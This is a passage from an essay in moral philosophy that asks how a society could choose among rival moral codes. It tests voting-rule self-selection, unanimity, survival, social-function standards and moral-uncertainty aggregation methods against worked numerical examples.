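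This happens because y beat x only with z and w on the ballot. Voters 4 and 5 ranked both between y and x, so each gave y three more points than x, while each of the other three voters gave x only one more point than y. When the society chooses between the rules, z and w are no longer on the ballot, so every gap is one point and the three voters outweigh the two. A rule is certain to select itself only if its winner never changes when losing options are removed. Among unanimous and neutral rules, only dictatorships always meet this condition.

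Plurality can also select another rule over itself. In the paper's other example, two voters rank x first, and the remaining three each have a different favourite and rank x last. Plurality selects x, while the Borda count selects y, which everybody ranks first or second. Three of the five voters prefer y to x, so a plurality vote between the two rules selects the Borda count.

An exception occurs when some option is a strong Condorcet winner, meaning that more than half of the voters prefer it to each of the others. The Condorcet rule, a form of majority rule, selects that option. If a rival rule selects a different option, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner and therefore prefers the Condorcet rule. When preferences always contain such a winner, the Condorcet rule is the only unanimous and neutral rule that treats all voters alike and always selects itself.

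But there isn't always a Condorcet winner. If three voters rank three policies a–b–c, b–c–a and c–a–b, two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Whichever policy a voting rule selects, a majority would prefer a rule that selects another. The society could keep changing its voting rule, just as the other society kept switching between the code that valued wealth and the one that valued leisure.

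Koray and Slinko found that a constitution can also avoid dictatorship by limiting the rival rules. If it excludes rules that sometimes select one option when everyone prefers another, some non-dictatorial rules always select themselves. A society could similarly limit its list of moral codes, but it would need a reason to exclude some codes, and their supporters might not accept that reason.

Several rules can also select themselves at the same time. Koray and Slinko describe nineteen voters whose preferences lead four rules, including plurality and the Borda count, to select four different options. The voters rank each rule as they rank the option it selects, so each rule selects itself. A society with these preferences could keep whichever of the four rules it already had, much as the society choosing a moral code could keep either the Priority code or the Rights code.

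### How moral codes differ from voting rules

Voting rules combine preferences that people already have, while a moral code supplies its own ranking. In the example with five voters, voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer x to y under either rule, so both rules start from the same preferences. When the society compares the Priority code with the Rights code, the ranking changes with the code, so there are no shared preferences that either side can appeal to.

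Koray's theorem doesn't show that only a dictatorial moral code could endorse itself. It applies to neutral rules, which depend only on how people rank the options, and a moral code of that kind couldn't specify whether welfare or rights mattered more. A dictatorship also always selects the dictator's favourite option, so it can't recommend a rival. The Welfare code can, because people who adopt it don't necessarily get the outcome with the most welfare, which depends on how they treat each other.

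We could make the two cases more alike by asking people to vote on the codes' outcomes according to their own preferences. Koray's result would then apply to whichever neutral and unanimous voting rule they used, but the ranking would come from the people instead of the codes. Their preferences might also change, because people who grow up with a moral code may come to prefer the kind of society it produces.

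## Can survival, social function or unanimous agreement rank the outcomes?

Testing each code by its own standard left the society with both the Priority code and the Rights code. To choose between them, it needs a neutral standard. It could look for outcomes on which all the codes agree, codes that last, or codes that serve whatever function morality has.

### Ranking only where no code objects

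The most cautious standard ranks one outcome above another only if no candidate code ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Economists apply the same rule to people's preferences and call it Pareto dominance. The resulting ranking never contradicts that of any candidate code, so nobody who holds one of the codes can complain about it.

Unanimous agreement ranks none of the outcomes in the example of the three codes, because the Welfare code and the Priority code put them in exactly opposite orders.

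Adding codes usually reduces the number of pairs of outcomes that the rule can rank. A new code can block any comparison that the others agreed on, and it can add a comparison only where all the others were indifferent. If each code ordered the outcomes at random and without ties, the chance that *n* codes would agree about a given pair would be 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/4 for three codes and 1/512 for ten. Real codes agree more often, since nearly all of them rank a plague below a good harvest. But a list as open as Nilekani's could include a code whose followers welcome plagues as deserved punishment.

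If every candidate has a veto, the rule cannot eliminate a code that ranks its own outcome strictly first, because that code blocks every rival. This protects even the Obedience code, whose commands are arbitrary. In the example, only the Welfare code lacks this protection. Both it and the Rights code rank the Rights outcome above the Welfare outcome, but the Priority code vetoes the change.

The result therefore depends on which codes have a veto:

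| Codes with a veto | Codes that remain |
|---|---|
| All three | All three |
| Welfare and Priority | All three |
| Priority and Rights | Priority and Rights |
| Welfare and Rights | Rights |

If the society ignored the Priority code, it could adopt the Rights code "unanimously". But deciding that a code's ranking of outcomes doesn't count is a moral judgement, even for codes most people would want to ignore, such as one in which cruelty is good.

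The unanimity rule also favours existing arrangements if a society changes its code only when the rule ranks another outcome higher. Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, discusses John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery. Most of his contemporaries thought owning slaves was permissible, and some, such as Cotton Mather, thought acquiring them was obligatory. If a code like Mather's could block a ranking, the rule would probably never have ranked abolition above slavery.

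### Ranking by survival

Societies with different moral codes have competed for thousands of years, and some codes have spread while others disappeared. A society could rank the outcomes of adopting different codes by how long each code would last, or by how many people would eventually hold it. Both are factual questions, though hard to answer.

This kind of selection depends on how well a code gets people to adopt it, keep it and pass it on, compared with its rivals. A code can do this by making its followers' lives go well. Kitcher suggests that Stone Age bands thrived when they learned to trade peacefully with their neighbours, so rules protecting outsiders spread too. But a code can also spread because its followers have many children, conquer their neighbours or kill anyone who leaves.

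Punishment makes survival an especially poor guide. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), Kitcher cites Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment allows cooperation "(or anything else)" to evolve in sizable groups. If punishment makes breaking a rule worse for people than keeping it, they have a reason to keep it whatever it requires. A rule's survival may therefore show only that people enforced it.

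Suppose we add a Crusade code to the list. It ranks outcomes by how few people die in war, and it requires its followers to attack every society that hasn't adopted it, on the theory that war will end once everyone has. Its armies usually win, but its followers then fight each other over who has truly adopted it. Everyone predicts that the code will produce a total welfare of 40, a score of 1 for the worst-off, 500 rights violations and more deaths in war than any other code. It starts with 1,000 followers and doubles them every generation, while the other codes keep 100,000 each. After seven generations it has 128,000 followers and is the most widespread code.

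All four codes, including the Crusade code, rank this outcome last, so the society can at least use unanimous agreement to rule it out. A ranking by spread, however, puts it first. Inferring "this outcome is better" from "this code will spread" requires the premise that spreading makes an outcome better, and every code on the list rejects that premise.

A defender of survival could instead treat it as a minimum requirement, since a society that has died out can't be doing well by anyone's standard. That is more plausible, but it rules out only codes that destroy their followers. It also isn't neutral, because some believers in the Rights code would say that a society ought not to survive if it could do so only by enslaving its neighbours.

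It is also unclear what counts as survival. A monastery that keeps the same rule for a thousand years with 200 members ranks above a movement that converts millions and collapses within a century if we measure how long a code lasts, but below it if we measure how far the code spreads. We can't use survival to choose between these measures, because each defines survival differently.

Kitcher's theory requires more than survival, although the London Review of Books' review of his book *The Ethical Project* describes it as the view that ethical beliefs are true if they survive human evolutionary and cultural development. By his own definition, people must have adopted a true ethical principle through a *progressive* change, and it must survive any further series of progressive changes. The definition depends mostly on the word "progressive", which he explains by what ethics is for.

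### Kitcher on failures of altruism

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher argues that ethics began as a social technology, a set of practices people invented to solve a problem. Our distant ancestors were psychological altruists to a limited extent, in that they sometimes adjusted their wishes to fit what they saw others wanting, without expecting anything in return. This allowed them to live together, but they often ignored each other's wishes. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures, and because of them our ancestors, like chimpanzees, had to spend much of their time making peace. He argues that the original function of ethics was to remedy these failures, and that the first rules probably required sharing and forbade starting fights.

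As with other technologies, solving one problem created others. Kitcher compares ethics to transport, where faster vehicles created a need for better roads and traffic rules. Sharing gave people a reason to produce more, which led to a division of labour and eventually to much larger ambitions. This gave ethics the further function of extending the possibilities of human life.

On this account, one code improves on another if it performs the functions of ethics more fully and efficiently. We can recognise such progress without knowing what a perfect code would be, just as engineers can improve a car without having an ideal car in mind.

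Ranking codes by how well they serve their functions becomes difficult when the functions conflict. Extending human possibilities tends to create inequality, because some people have more opportunity than others to develop their talents. In the example, the Priority code might better ensure that people respond to the wishes of the worst-off, while the Rights code, with its total of 100, might do more to extend what people can achieve. Kitcher rejects a version of unanimity for functions, under which a change is progressive only if no function suffers. He also rejects the opposite rule, which counts any gain as progress regardless of the losses. He wants people to deliberate about which combinations of gains and losses to accept, and he proposes renewed emphasis on the original function.

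His critics question the choice of that function and the weight he gives it. In *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, Buchanan (2012) finds two functions in Kitcher's account. One is to avoid the harmful social effects of altruism failures, such as fights and the effort of making peace. The other is to remedy the failures themselves, whether or not this is the best way to avoid those effects. A ruling elite could avoid many of the effects by terrifying everyone it neglects. Kitcher doesn't count this as ethical progress, because the altruism failures remain. Buchanan objects that valuing a response to everyone's wishes for its own sake "looks awfully like a moral commitment".

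Buchanan thinks that Kitcher treats the two functions as one because they coincided in the small bands where Kitcher says ethics began. Each band needed the cooperation of all its adults, so each adult could threaten to withdraw and in effect had a veto. A band could keep the peace only by taking everyone's wishes into account. Once some people had much more power than others, keeping the peace no longer required this.

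Kitcher replies that an altruism failure is any failure to respond to others, and that he doesn't assume in advance that everyone's wishes must count equally. He says it was an empirical fact about Stone Age life that people couldn't remedy these failures without considering every member of the band. He adds that people now need to respond to others more widely because they affect each other over much greater distances. This answers the charge that he assumed morality from the start. But if facts about power once made it necessary to consider everybody, different facts could make it unnecessary. A ruler with an efficient police force, for example, may need nothing from the poorest people he affects.

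Ethics might also have had a different origin. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Ethical Project* lists other possible origins for our capacity to follow norms, including a need to eat together without disgusting each other and a need to avoid poisons and parasites. If the first proved correct, hardly anyone would conclude that the best moral code is the one that best prevents disgust at shared meals. Most of us care about altruism failures because they hurt people, and we would still care if ethics had begun this way.

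Kitcher replies to the related complaint that "function" is a moral notion in disguise. He argues that a function comes from a problem, in this case a situation that would frustrate almost any human being, whatever their aims. We can discover this by observation, much as we discovered that people normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes. His reply is convincing for a band that is always on the edge of violence, but it is less helpful for choosing between two codes that both prevent violence and distribute the benefits differently, because each choice then frustrates different people.

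### Who decides how much each function counts?

In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues like the idea that ethical progress means improving on what we have, but they deny that we can learn from the history of ethics which of its functions should take priority when they conflict. As they read him, Kitcher defends giving priority to the original function because doing so is coherent with his other proposals and continuous with the past. But many harsh and simplistic codes are coherent, and continuity may be only a practical necessity. We regard the abolition of slavery as progress because it fits our most important values, and we would still regard it as progress if it had made our ethical practice less coherent.

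Kitcher answers that he never meant coherence to justify ethics from scratch. People who ask how to weigh the functions already have moral commitments and factual beliefs, and want to know how to revise them. He argues that anyone who would abandon the original function must offer a workable way for people to keep deciding how to live together. He adds that it is hard even to say who would belong to the favoured group. The community has to set the weights, though philosophers can propose them.

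So the ranking now depends on how the community decides, not on history. Kitcher's ideal discussion includes all human beings, even future ones. Its participants must be free of certain factual errors, and each must give some priority to what the others want. These conditions are attractive, but someone who thinks that the talented should flourish at other people's expense can't enter the discussion without first giving weight to the people she wants to ignore. The rules of the discussion already assume the original function, which she disputes.

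### Copp on what societies need

Copp, whose argument against a supreme standard appeared earlier, sets out a functional theory in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995). He starts from the idea that a society needs a shared moral code so that its members can get along, cope with common difficulties and cooperate to meet their needs. Some codes would serve this purpose better than others. On his theory, a code is justified for a society if it would be rational for the society to choose that code over any alternative, given the society's needs and values.

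As a safeguard against circularity, the theory requires us to discount the society's *moral* values when we compare codes, as Copp explains in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* He imagines a society whose members firmly believe that birth control is wrong. If a code that permits it would serve their needs better, that code can be the justified one, even though they would reject it.

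The appeal to rational choice could lead to a regress, because a standard of rational choice needs justifying too. Copp argued in the book that the regress was harmless, but he now prefers a version that leaves rational choice out. In this version, the justified code is the one that would best enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values.

This still requires a judgement about which needs count. Copp holds that a society can't meet its own needs unless it enables its members to meet theirs. Suppose meeting a person's basic needs takes 4 units of welfare. Everyone then meets them under all three codes, since the lowest score is 5. If it takes 8 units, the Rights code fails, and if it takes 20, only the Priority code passes. Anyone would count food and shelter as basic needs, but it is harder to say whether education or self-respect is one. A believer in the Rights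 code could accept a broad list of needs and ask why it leaves out freedom from rights violations.

It also matters how many members have to meet their needs. A society might cooperate very well while keeping one person in a thousand at forced labour. If that served the society's needs best, Copp's theory would seem to permit it. Leist (1997), in *For Society – Against Morality?*, argues against placing society at the centre of moral philosophy and charges, among other things, that Copp's theory has "nasty" implications. Copp (1998), in *Morality and Society*, replies that the theory is compatible with some moral standards holding in every society, and that moral truths, although they could in principle have been different, are most likely "morally necessary". He also thinks that nobody should expect decisive arguments here, only a clear account of a theory's advantages and disadvantages.

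A believer in the Rights code might agree that the Priority code serves society's needs best, but still see no reason to adopt it. Copp holds that morality has authority because it enables people to live together in thriving communities, and that it is a mistake to look for something more. He treats whether it is rational to be moral as a separate question about how two kinds of standard are related. He calls this statement of his position "dogmatic and oversimplified". The authority he describes is modest. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality in a Natural World*, a review of his later essays, Copp denies that morality provides objective or overriding reasons for action.

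That is consistent with his view that no standard is supreme, but it doesn't answer the believer in the Rights code, who wanted to know whether serving a society's needs is what makes a code right.

### Wong on cooperation and flourishing

David Wong gives morality a broader function. According to a review of his book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks morality exists to promote individual flourishing as well as social cooperation. To do this adequately, a morality must address certain basic human interests, including physical and social needs and the need for knowledge. We can reject a code that neglects these interests or leaves people unable to cooperate.

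Deciding what counts as flourishing is likely to involve a value judgement. Someone from a tradition that prizes community may think a person flourishes by fulfilling her duties to her family, while someone from a tradition that prizes autonomy may think she flourishes by choosing her own path. In defence, Wong grounds the basic interests in psychology, anthropology and evolutionary biology. These fields can establish what people everywhere tend to want, but we still have to decide how much each want matters.

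Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, compares these two kinds of tradition and argues that there is no single true or most justified morality. He thinks this is part of the best explanation of our hardest moral disagreements. His functional standard can rule out bad codes, but it may not help a society that has narrowed its choice to the Priority code and the Rights code.

The later book pairs cooperation with "internal motivational coherence", which means roughly that a person's motives fit together. Coherence is easier than flourishing to assess without taking a moral side. But a fanatic's motives may fit together perfectly, so it is less clear why we should want a code to produce coherence.

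### Adding moral content to a function

A standard can avoid moral disputes by leaving most outcomes unranked, as unanimity does, or by measuring something that few people value for its own sake, as survival does. Standards based on social function can move between these extremes, depending on what we include in the function.

Suppose the society adds an Order code to its list, under which rulers keep the peace by punishing anyone who protests when they ignore his wishes. It then tries four versions of what a moral code is for, each more demanding than the last:

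| What a code must do | Codes that pass |
|---|---|
| Keep its society in existence | Welfare, Priority, Rights, Order, Crusade |
| Also keep the peace | Welfare, Priority, Rights, Order |
| Also give some weight to everyone's wishes | Welfare, Priority, Rights |
| Also give everyone at least 20 units of welfare | Priority |

Almost everybody can accept the first requirement, but it eliminates none of the codes. The second removes the Crusade code, which fails by its own standard anyway. The third removes the Order code, whose rulers will object that they promised only peace. Only the fourth separates the Priority code from the Rights code, and believers in the Rights code have no more reason to accept this requirement than they had to accept the Priority code.

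## Can the candidate codes be combined into one ranking?

The society could let all the codes rank the outcomes together instead of looking for a standard that every code accepts. Philosophers have developed ways of doing this for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to act anyway.

*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a human named Greg and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would completely cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. Splitting it would almost completely cure Greg and half cure both chimpanzees. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as human welfare. A complete cure is worth 100 for anyone whose welfare counts, an almost complete cure 99, and a half cure 50.

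| Option | If chimpanzees don't count | If they count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| All to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is the second-best option whichever view is true. It still looks like the right choice, because either alternative risks a serious wrong for a very small gain.

The rule behind this answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is how strongly the theory favours it. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. We multiply each theory's score for an option by our credence in the theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest sum:

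expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory *i*) × (theory *i*'s score for A)

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by comparing moral uncertainty with other kinds. Suppose a bet pays a dollar if the 1,000th digit of π is a 7. The answer is a necessary truth, but if you haven't worked it out, it is reasonable to pay up to ten cents for the bet. So the fact that moral truths are necessary is no reason to ignore our uncertainty about them. They also imagine Sophie, who won't eat persons but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which it was before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

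### Believing a code and adopting it

Susan chooses between acts, but the society chooses which code to adopt. Each code therefore enters the calculation twice, as a theory that might be true and as an option. Good arguments for a code raise its credence as a theory, but its score as an option depends on how good the results of adopting it are.

A code can do well in one role and badly in the other, so the society could have good reason to adopt a code that everyone believes is false. Suppose somebody designs a Compromise code that would produce a total of 95, a score of 25 for the worst-off and 8 rights violations. Nobody thinks it is true, so it has a credence of 0. But the Welfare, Priority and Rights codes all rank its outcome second, and it would win under any of the methods below that add up scores.

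It also matters whose credences we use. Someone who is certain that the Priority code is true has a credence of 1 in it, so her calculation just reproduces that code's ranking. In a society of convinced believers in different codes, nobody has any uncertainty to take into account. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses credences to stand for the proportion of people who support each theory. The calculation then becomes a kind of vote and has to be defended as fair to the people involved, which is a different argument from Susan's.

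To give the method its best chance, suppose everyone in the society has a credence of 0.28 in the Welfare code, 0.44 in the Priority code and 0.28 in the Rights code.

### Scores without a common unit

The simplest calculation uses the scores from the original predictions and counts violations as negative. The Rights outcome gets 0.28 × 100 + 0.44 × 5 + 0.28 × (−5) = 28.8. The Priority outcome gets 27.2 and the Welfare outcome 18.4, so the society should adopt the Rights code.

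However, this sum adds amounts of welfare to numbers of violations. If we halve the unit used to measure the welfare of the worst-off, the figures 10, 30 and 5 become 20, 60 and 10. The Priority outcome now scores higher than the Rights outcome, by 40.4 to 31.0, even though no one's views have changed.

Multiplying all of a cardinal theory's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change what the theory recommends. So the scores alone don't determine how the gaps between them compare with the gaps between another theory's scores. To compare those gaps, we need an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that more is at stake according to one theory than according to another.

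Such comparisons are difficult even between theories that care about the same thing. MacAskill and colleagues consider a utilitarian, who counts every year of healthy life equally, and a prioritarian, who values a life by the square root of its length. Both think that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. We might therefore set the exchange rate between the theories by assuming that saving one person is worth the same on both.

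- If the person is 16 and would live nine more years, the utilitarian counts a gain of 9 and the prioritarian a gain of √25 − √16 = 1. One prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units.
- If the person is 64 and would live nine more years, the utilitarian again counts 9, but the prioritarian counts √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit is now worth about 16.5 utilitarian units.

The exchange rate between two theories can determine which one prevails in almost every decision. Total utilitarians want the most welfare overall, and average utilitarians want the most per person. If we treat the two theories as having equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant, the total view will outweigh the average view in nearly every decision about population in a world of billions. The reverse happens if we equate their stakes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

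### Giving each theory an equal say

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good according to every theory, and the worst as equally bad. We can do this by rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. To do this, we subtract the theory's average score from each of its scores and divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For example, the Priority code's scores of 10, 30 and 5 have an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 10.8, so the 30 becomes 15/10.8, or about 1.39. Both methods are forms of normalisation.

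| Method | Welfare outcome | Priority outcome | Rights outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 18.4 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Equal range (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Equal variance | −0.49 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The Priority code wins under both methods of normalisation.

Lockhart defended his principle as "fair competition among moral theories", like counting everyone's vote equally however strongly they feel. Andrew Sepielli objected that the principle was arbitrary, since we could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. He also pointed out that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness can't tell us how much is at stake according to a theory. But they think that if there is no fact about how two theories compare, we should at least avoid favouring either, and they argue that equal variance does this best.

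One of their arguments is geometric. With three options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. A theory that gives every option the same score lies on the line where all three coordinates are equal, and has no influence on what we choose. The further a theory is from that line, the more influence it has. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. Their second argument measures a theory's influence by how much a small increase in our credence in it improves our expected choice, according to that theory's scores. If we start with no idea how our credence will be divided, this improvement should be the same for every theory. They report a proof that only equal variance achieves this.

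Equal range can fail badly when a theory puts nearly everything into two categories. In their example, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. The rest of her credence is in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible option is to force ten billion people to live in agony. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. If we equalise the ranges over every possible choice, lying is as bad on the first theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the second. She would therefore have to tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory were a millionth of a per cent.

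Equal variance is better in this case, but it doesn't remove moral judgement from the comparison of outcomes. With the society's figures, it gives the same ranking as this formula:

total welfare + 1.81 × (welfare of the worst-off) − 0.87 × (rights violations)

A believer in the Rights code could reasonably ask why a violation should count for only 0.87 of a unit of welfare. That number comes from how the scores happened to be spread out and from the society's credences. The formula is an unintended master code, a moral standard that none of the three codes contains but that the society would use to judge them all.

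### The list of options

The weights in the formula also depend on which outcomes we list. Suppose the society lists two versions of the Priority code that would have the same outcome. The duplicate changes the averages and the spreads, and under equal variance this makes the Priority code lose to the Rights code, 0.19 to 0.21.

MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. If the two versions of the Priority code split the original's size of 1/3, the original result returns. This works well for duplicates, but real codes differ by degrees, so someone has to decide whether two similar codes should share one place on the list or each have their own.

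Adding a code that nobody would choose can also change the winner. Suppose the society adds a Neglect code, which would produce a total of 70, a score of 0 for the worst-off and 40 violations. It does no better than any of the original three on any measure. Under equal range, however, the Priority code's scale then runs from 0 to 30 instead of 5 to 30, so the gap on that scale between the Priority outcome and the Rights outcome shrinks by a sixth. The Rights code now wins by 0.63 to 0.60.

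We could avoid this by normalising over every conceivable option, not just those on the list. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively decide against it, partly because nobody could work out how a theory's scores are spread over everything conceivable. They accept that removing a losing option can change the winner. That may be tolerable for a person with a few clear options, but a society drawing up a list of moral codes has much more freedom over what to include.

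### Codes that give only an order

Some codes only rank outcomes, so they have no sizes to normalise. The obvious alternative is the Borda count, which here gives an outcome 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. With one vote per code, the Rights outcome wins with 4 points, ahead of the Priority outcome with 3 and the Welfare outcome with 2.

Now suppose the society gives a vote to a fourth code, which nobody proposes to adopt but which ranks the three outcomes as the Priority code does. The Priority outcome wins by 5 points to 4. Anyone who can add codes to the list of voters can therefore change the result by thinking of variations on her favourite. (Adding a duplicate to the list of *options* had the opposite effect under equal variance.)

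MacAskill and colleagues multiply each theory's points by our credence in it. Splitting a theory into two versions then makes no difference, provided the versions divide its original credence between them. With the society's credences, the Priority outcome wins by 1.16 to 1.12. But adding the Neglect code to the options makes the Rights code win here too.

We could instead choose the Condorcet winner, if there is one, counting credences as votes. Here it is the Rights outcome, because the theories that rank it above the Priority outcome have a combined credence of 0.56, and so do those that rank it above the Welfare outcome. MacAskill and colleagues reject methods of this kind because becoming more confident in a theory can produce a result that the theory ranks lower, which can't happen with the Borda count. In their example, a military commander has four options and divides her credence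 among five theories. When she becomes more confident in one theory, the method switches from that theory's second-ranked option to its third.

Often some theories specify how much better one option is than another, while others only rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues "very tentatively" suggest treating Borda points as scores for the theories that only rank, and giving those scores the same variance as the other theories' scores. If the Rights code provides only a ranking, this method reduces the Priority outcome's lead from 0.05 to 0.002. So the winner could depend on whether believers in the Rights code have a view about how much worse 40 violations are than 20.

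### Comparisons that don't depend on the list

All these methods use only the pattern of a theory's scores. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this pattern alone can't determine how theories compare. Suppose two utilitarian theories agree about humans, but only the second counts animals. The options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. The natural scores are 0, 100 and 100 on the first theory and 0, 100 and 500 on the second. Equalising the ranges changes the second theory's scores to 0, 20 and 100. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would then have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as she had thought.

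They therefore use equal variance only when theories can't be compared, and propose a universal scale for when they can. The idea comes from a debate about mass. On one view, an object's mass is a property it has in itself, and it is heavier than other objects because of that property. It then makes sense to suppose that everything could have been twice as massive. Similarly, if options have amounts of choiceworthiness in themselves, two theories could agree on every ranking of options and on the ratios of the gaps between them, while one held that twice as much was at stake.

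For example, suppose someone who has always valued her family more than strangers comes to value everyone equally. She might now value her family only as much as she used to value strangers, or value strangers as much as she has always valued her family. Both changes lead to a utilitarian theory with the same recommendations, but more is at stake under the second because it places more value on everyone's welfare.

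A universal scale would not be a master code, because its comparisons would be facts and not a standard that somebody had chosen. But those facts are hard to establish. Suppose the raw scores are correct except that the Priority code's stakes might be somewhat larger. If they are more than about 15 per cent larger, the Priority code wins instead of the Rights code. MacAskill and colleagues say we should decide how likely each version of a theory is by the usual methods of ethics, including intuitions about particular cases. People who disagree about the codes will probably disagree about these likelihoods too.

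Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* proposes, more modestly, to compare theories only when they have enough content in common. His example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is. The two theories she considers agree about pleasure, so she can use it as the common unit. If her credence in the theory that only pleasure counts is *p*, an option's expected value is its pleasure plus (1 − *p*) times its beauty. When *p* is 0.7, an option with 4 units of pleasure and 10 of beauty is worth 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.

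In other cases the comparison is only rough. Suppose a theory gives twice as much weight to people below some threshold of well-being as to people above it. Compared with utilitarianism, it might give more weight to the badly off or less to the well-off. Tarsney suggests looking at the reasons behind the theory. If they don't settle the matter, we can still assume the theory gives the badly off between one and two times as much weight as utilitarianism does.

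The Welfare and Priority codes both value the welfare of the worst-off. If they value it equally, combining just these two codes gives the Priority outcome a score of 32.8, the Rights outcome 30.2 and the Welfare outcome 29.6. If the Priority code values it more, the Priority outcome's lead increases, so a rough comparison of how much the two codes value it is enough to rank the Priority outcome first.

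The Rights code shares no such content with the others. Tarsney speculates that we may have to guess which family of theories is correct and then make comparisons only within that family. The Welfare and Priority codes have a combined credence of 0.72, so the society would choose their family and adopt the Priority code. The society's credence of 0.28 in the Rights code would have no effect. The result therefore depends heavily on where we draw the boundaries between families.

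MacAskill and colleagues doubt that shared content is enough to explain comparisons even within a family. Suppose someone considers three theories. The first values a unit of pleasure as much as a unit of knowledge, the second values a unit of knowledge as much as a unit of beauty, and the third values a unit of beauty as much as two units of pleasure. If each good had the same value on every theory that recognised it, one unit of pleasure would be worth as much as two. In longer work, Tarsney avoids this by requiring the person to have some belief that explains why the value of a good changes from one theory to another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes the kind of comparison Tarsney set out to explain.

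On Stefan Riedener's constructivist view, comparisons between theories result from reasonable deliberation about what to do when we are uncertain, and don't exist before it. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in one theory and 90 per cent in another, and it is reasonable for her to do what the first recommends. If she should maximise expected choiceworthiness, at least nine times as much must be at stake on the first theory as on the second.

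MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the order of explanation backwards. They imagine Kate, who has 20 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view that we have strong obligations to give to the very poor. She should probably donate, but we think so because we can already see that much more is at stake if Singer is right. The objection is especially serious for the society, because if it needs to know which code it would be reasonable to adopt before it can compare the codes' stakes, the comparison can't help it choose one. Riedener could reply that epistemic norms govern the deliberation, so people can't just pick the comparison that gives the answer they want. But those norms would have to favour one comparison without relying on a prior view about which code to adopt.

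### Doing without a common scale

The society could avoid comparisons by following the theory it finds most credible, a view called My Favourite Theory. That theory is the Priority code, which has a credence of 0.44.

But suppose people notice that the Priority code comes in two slightly different versions and give each a credence of 0.22. The Welfare and Rights codes now have the highest credence, at 0.28 each, and both rank the Rights outcome first. The society should therefore adopt the Rights code, even though people believe in giving priority to the worst-off as strongly as before.

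Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, reply that two versions count as one theory if we are certain we will never face a choice on which they disagree. This rule is definite, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes the problem worse, because real people are unsure about many details that could someday affect a choice. They describe someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 theories that give priority to the worse-off in slightly different ways. My Favourite Theory would require her to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 others agreed that doing so was wrong.

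A better variation is to choose the option that is most likely to be best. Splitting theories doesn't affect this rule, which selects the Rights code because the theories that rank the Rights outcome first have a combined credence of 0.56. But like My Favourite Theory, it ignores how much is at stake, so Susan would have to give the whole vial either to Greg or to the chimpanzees.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explore treating the decision as a negotiation between parts of a person, each committed to a different theory. John Nash's solution, one standard solution to bargaining problems, starts from what each side would get if the talks failed. For each option, we calculate how much each theory gains over that point, raise each gain to the power of our credence in the theory, and multiply the results. We then choose the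 option with the largest product. Doubling all of a theory's scores multiplies every product by the same amount, so the theories don't need a common unit.

The result of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail, so the society has to agree on a fallback first. Suppose the fallback gives each code its own worst outcome. Every outcome in the example comes last in one of the rankings, so every outcome's product is zero. The only useful bargain is then a lottery, and the best one gives the Rights code a 44 per cent chance and the Priority code 56 per cent. If the fallback is instead to pick one of the three codes at random, the Rights code's chance rises to 57 per cent, which makes it the more likely of the two. People who understand the calculation will disagree about the fallback for the same reasons that they disagree about the codes.

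Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better overall than bargaining. The main attraction of bargaining is that a theory with a tiny credence is less likely to determine the decision. If someone has any credence in a theory on which violating a right is infinitely bad, no finite benefit can outweigh a violation in the expected choiceworthiness calculation. MacAskill and colleagues call this problem fanaticism and point out that it also arises outside ethics, because a small chance of an infinitely good heaven has the same effect on ordinary decisions. They also suggest that absolutist theories may only rank options, without saying how much worse one is than another, in which case the calculation would include no infinite values.

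### How much do the credences decide?

The result in the example is close. If the Welfare and Rights codes always have equal credence, the method determines how much credence the Priority code must have to overtake the Rights code.

| Method | Priority code wins if its credence is above |
|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.417 |
| Equal variance | 0.427 |
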